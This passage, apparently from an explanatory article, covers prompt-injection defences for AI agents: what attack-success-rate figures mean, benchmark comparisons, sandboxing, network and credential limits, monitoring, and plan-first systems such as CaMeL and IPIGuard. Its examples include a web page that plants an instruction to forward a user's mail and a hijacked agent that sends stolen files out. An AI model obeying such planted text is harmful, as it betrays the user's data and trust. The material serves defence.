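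Even a very low attack success rate is ambiguous unless it is clear what is being counted. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios an attacker can break within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is very robust on these tasks. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios, since 1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others.

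Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result up to then on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. An outside benchmark makes it easier to compare developers because it can use the same attacks and definition of success for all of them. None of the figures in the table shows how many techniques still work.

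### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Every defence so far tries to keep the model from obeying the payload. A developer can also assume that some trigger will eventually work, and limit the damage. If an agent has no access to the user's passwords, an injection can't make it reveal them. This is true for every trigger, including new kinds nobody has seen before, as long as software outside the model enforces the limit.

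The software developer Willison (2026) endorses this approach for coding agents that run unattended. The advice is to:

- run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that separates it from the rest of the computer
- restrict which outside servers it can contact
- keep passwords, access keys and personal folders out of its reach
- monitor what it does

In the case that prompted this advice, the environment around the agent led to the exploit. It was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the malicious website. A defence that looks for triggers would have found none, but a sandbox can still contain the damage.

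Another approach limits the order of actions. He and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and IPIGuard, that plan the task before the agent reads any outside text. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to a colleague. The plan is to read the page, summarise it and send the summary. If the page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the agent can't obey it, because the plan has no such step.

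The page could still make the model add a chirp or a false claim to the summary, which the agent would then send to the colleague. Limits of this kind control which actions an agent takes, but give less protection against misleading content within a permitted action.

They also make agents less useful, because the same permissions often serve both the user and the attacker. Cutting off a coding agent's internet access stops it from sending stolen files to an outside server, but also from downloading a missing software library. A fixed plan suits a task whose steps are known in advance, but works much less well for a request such as "deal with the messages in my inbox", where the right actions depend on what the messages say. He and colleagues left planning systems out of their comparison for a related reason, arguing that a reliable test needs tasks in which both security and usefulness depend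 on outside text.

A developer can recover some of this usefulness by letting the user approve actions that the limits would otherwise block. But frequent requests take time, and users may start to approve them without reading them. This works best when the agent can do most of its work with few permissions and needs approval only for rare, serious actions such as payments. Strict limits would remove much of the reason for using an agent that routinely sends messages and makes payments, so its safety still depends partly on the model's ability to resist triggers.
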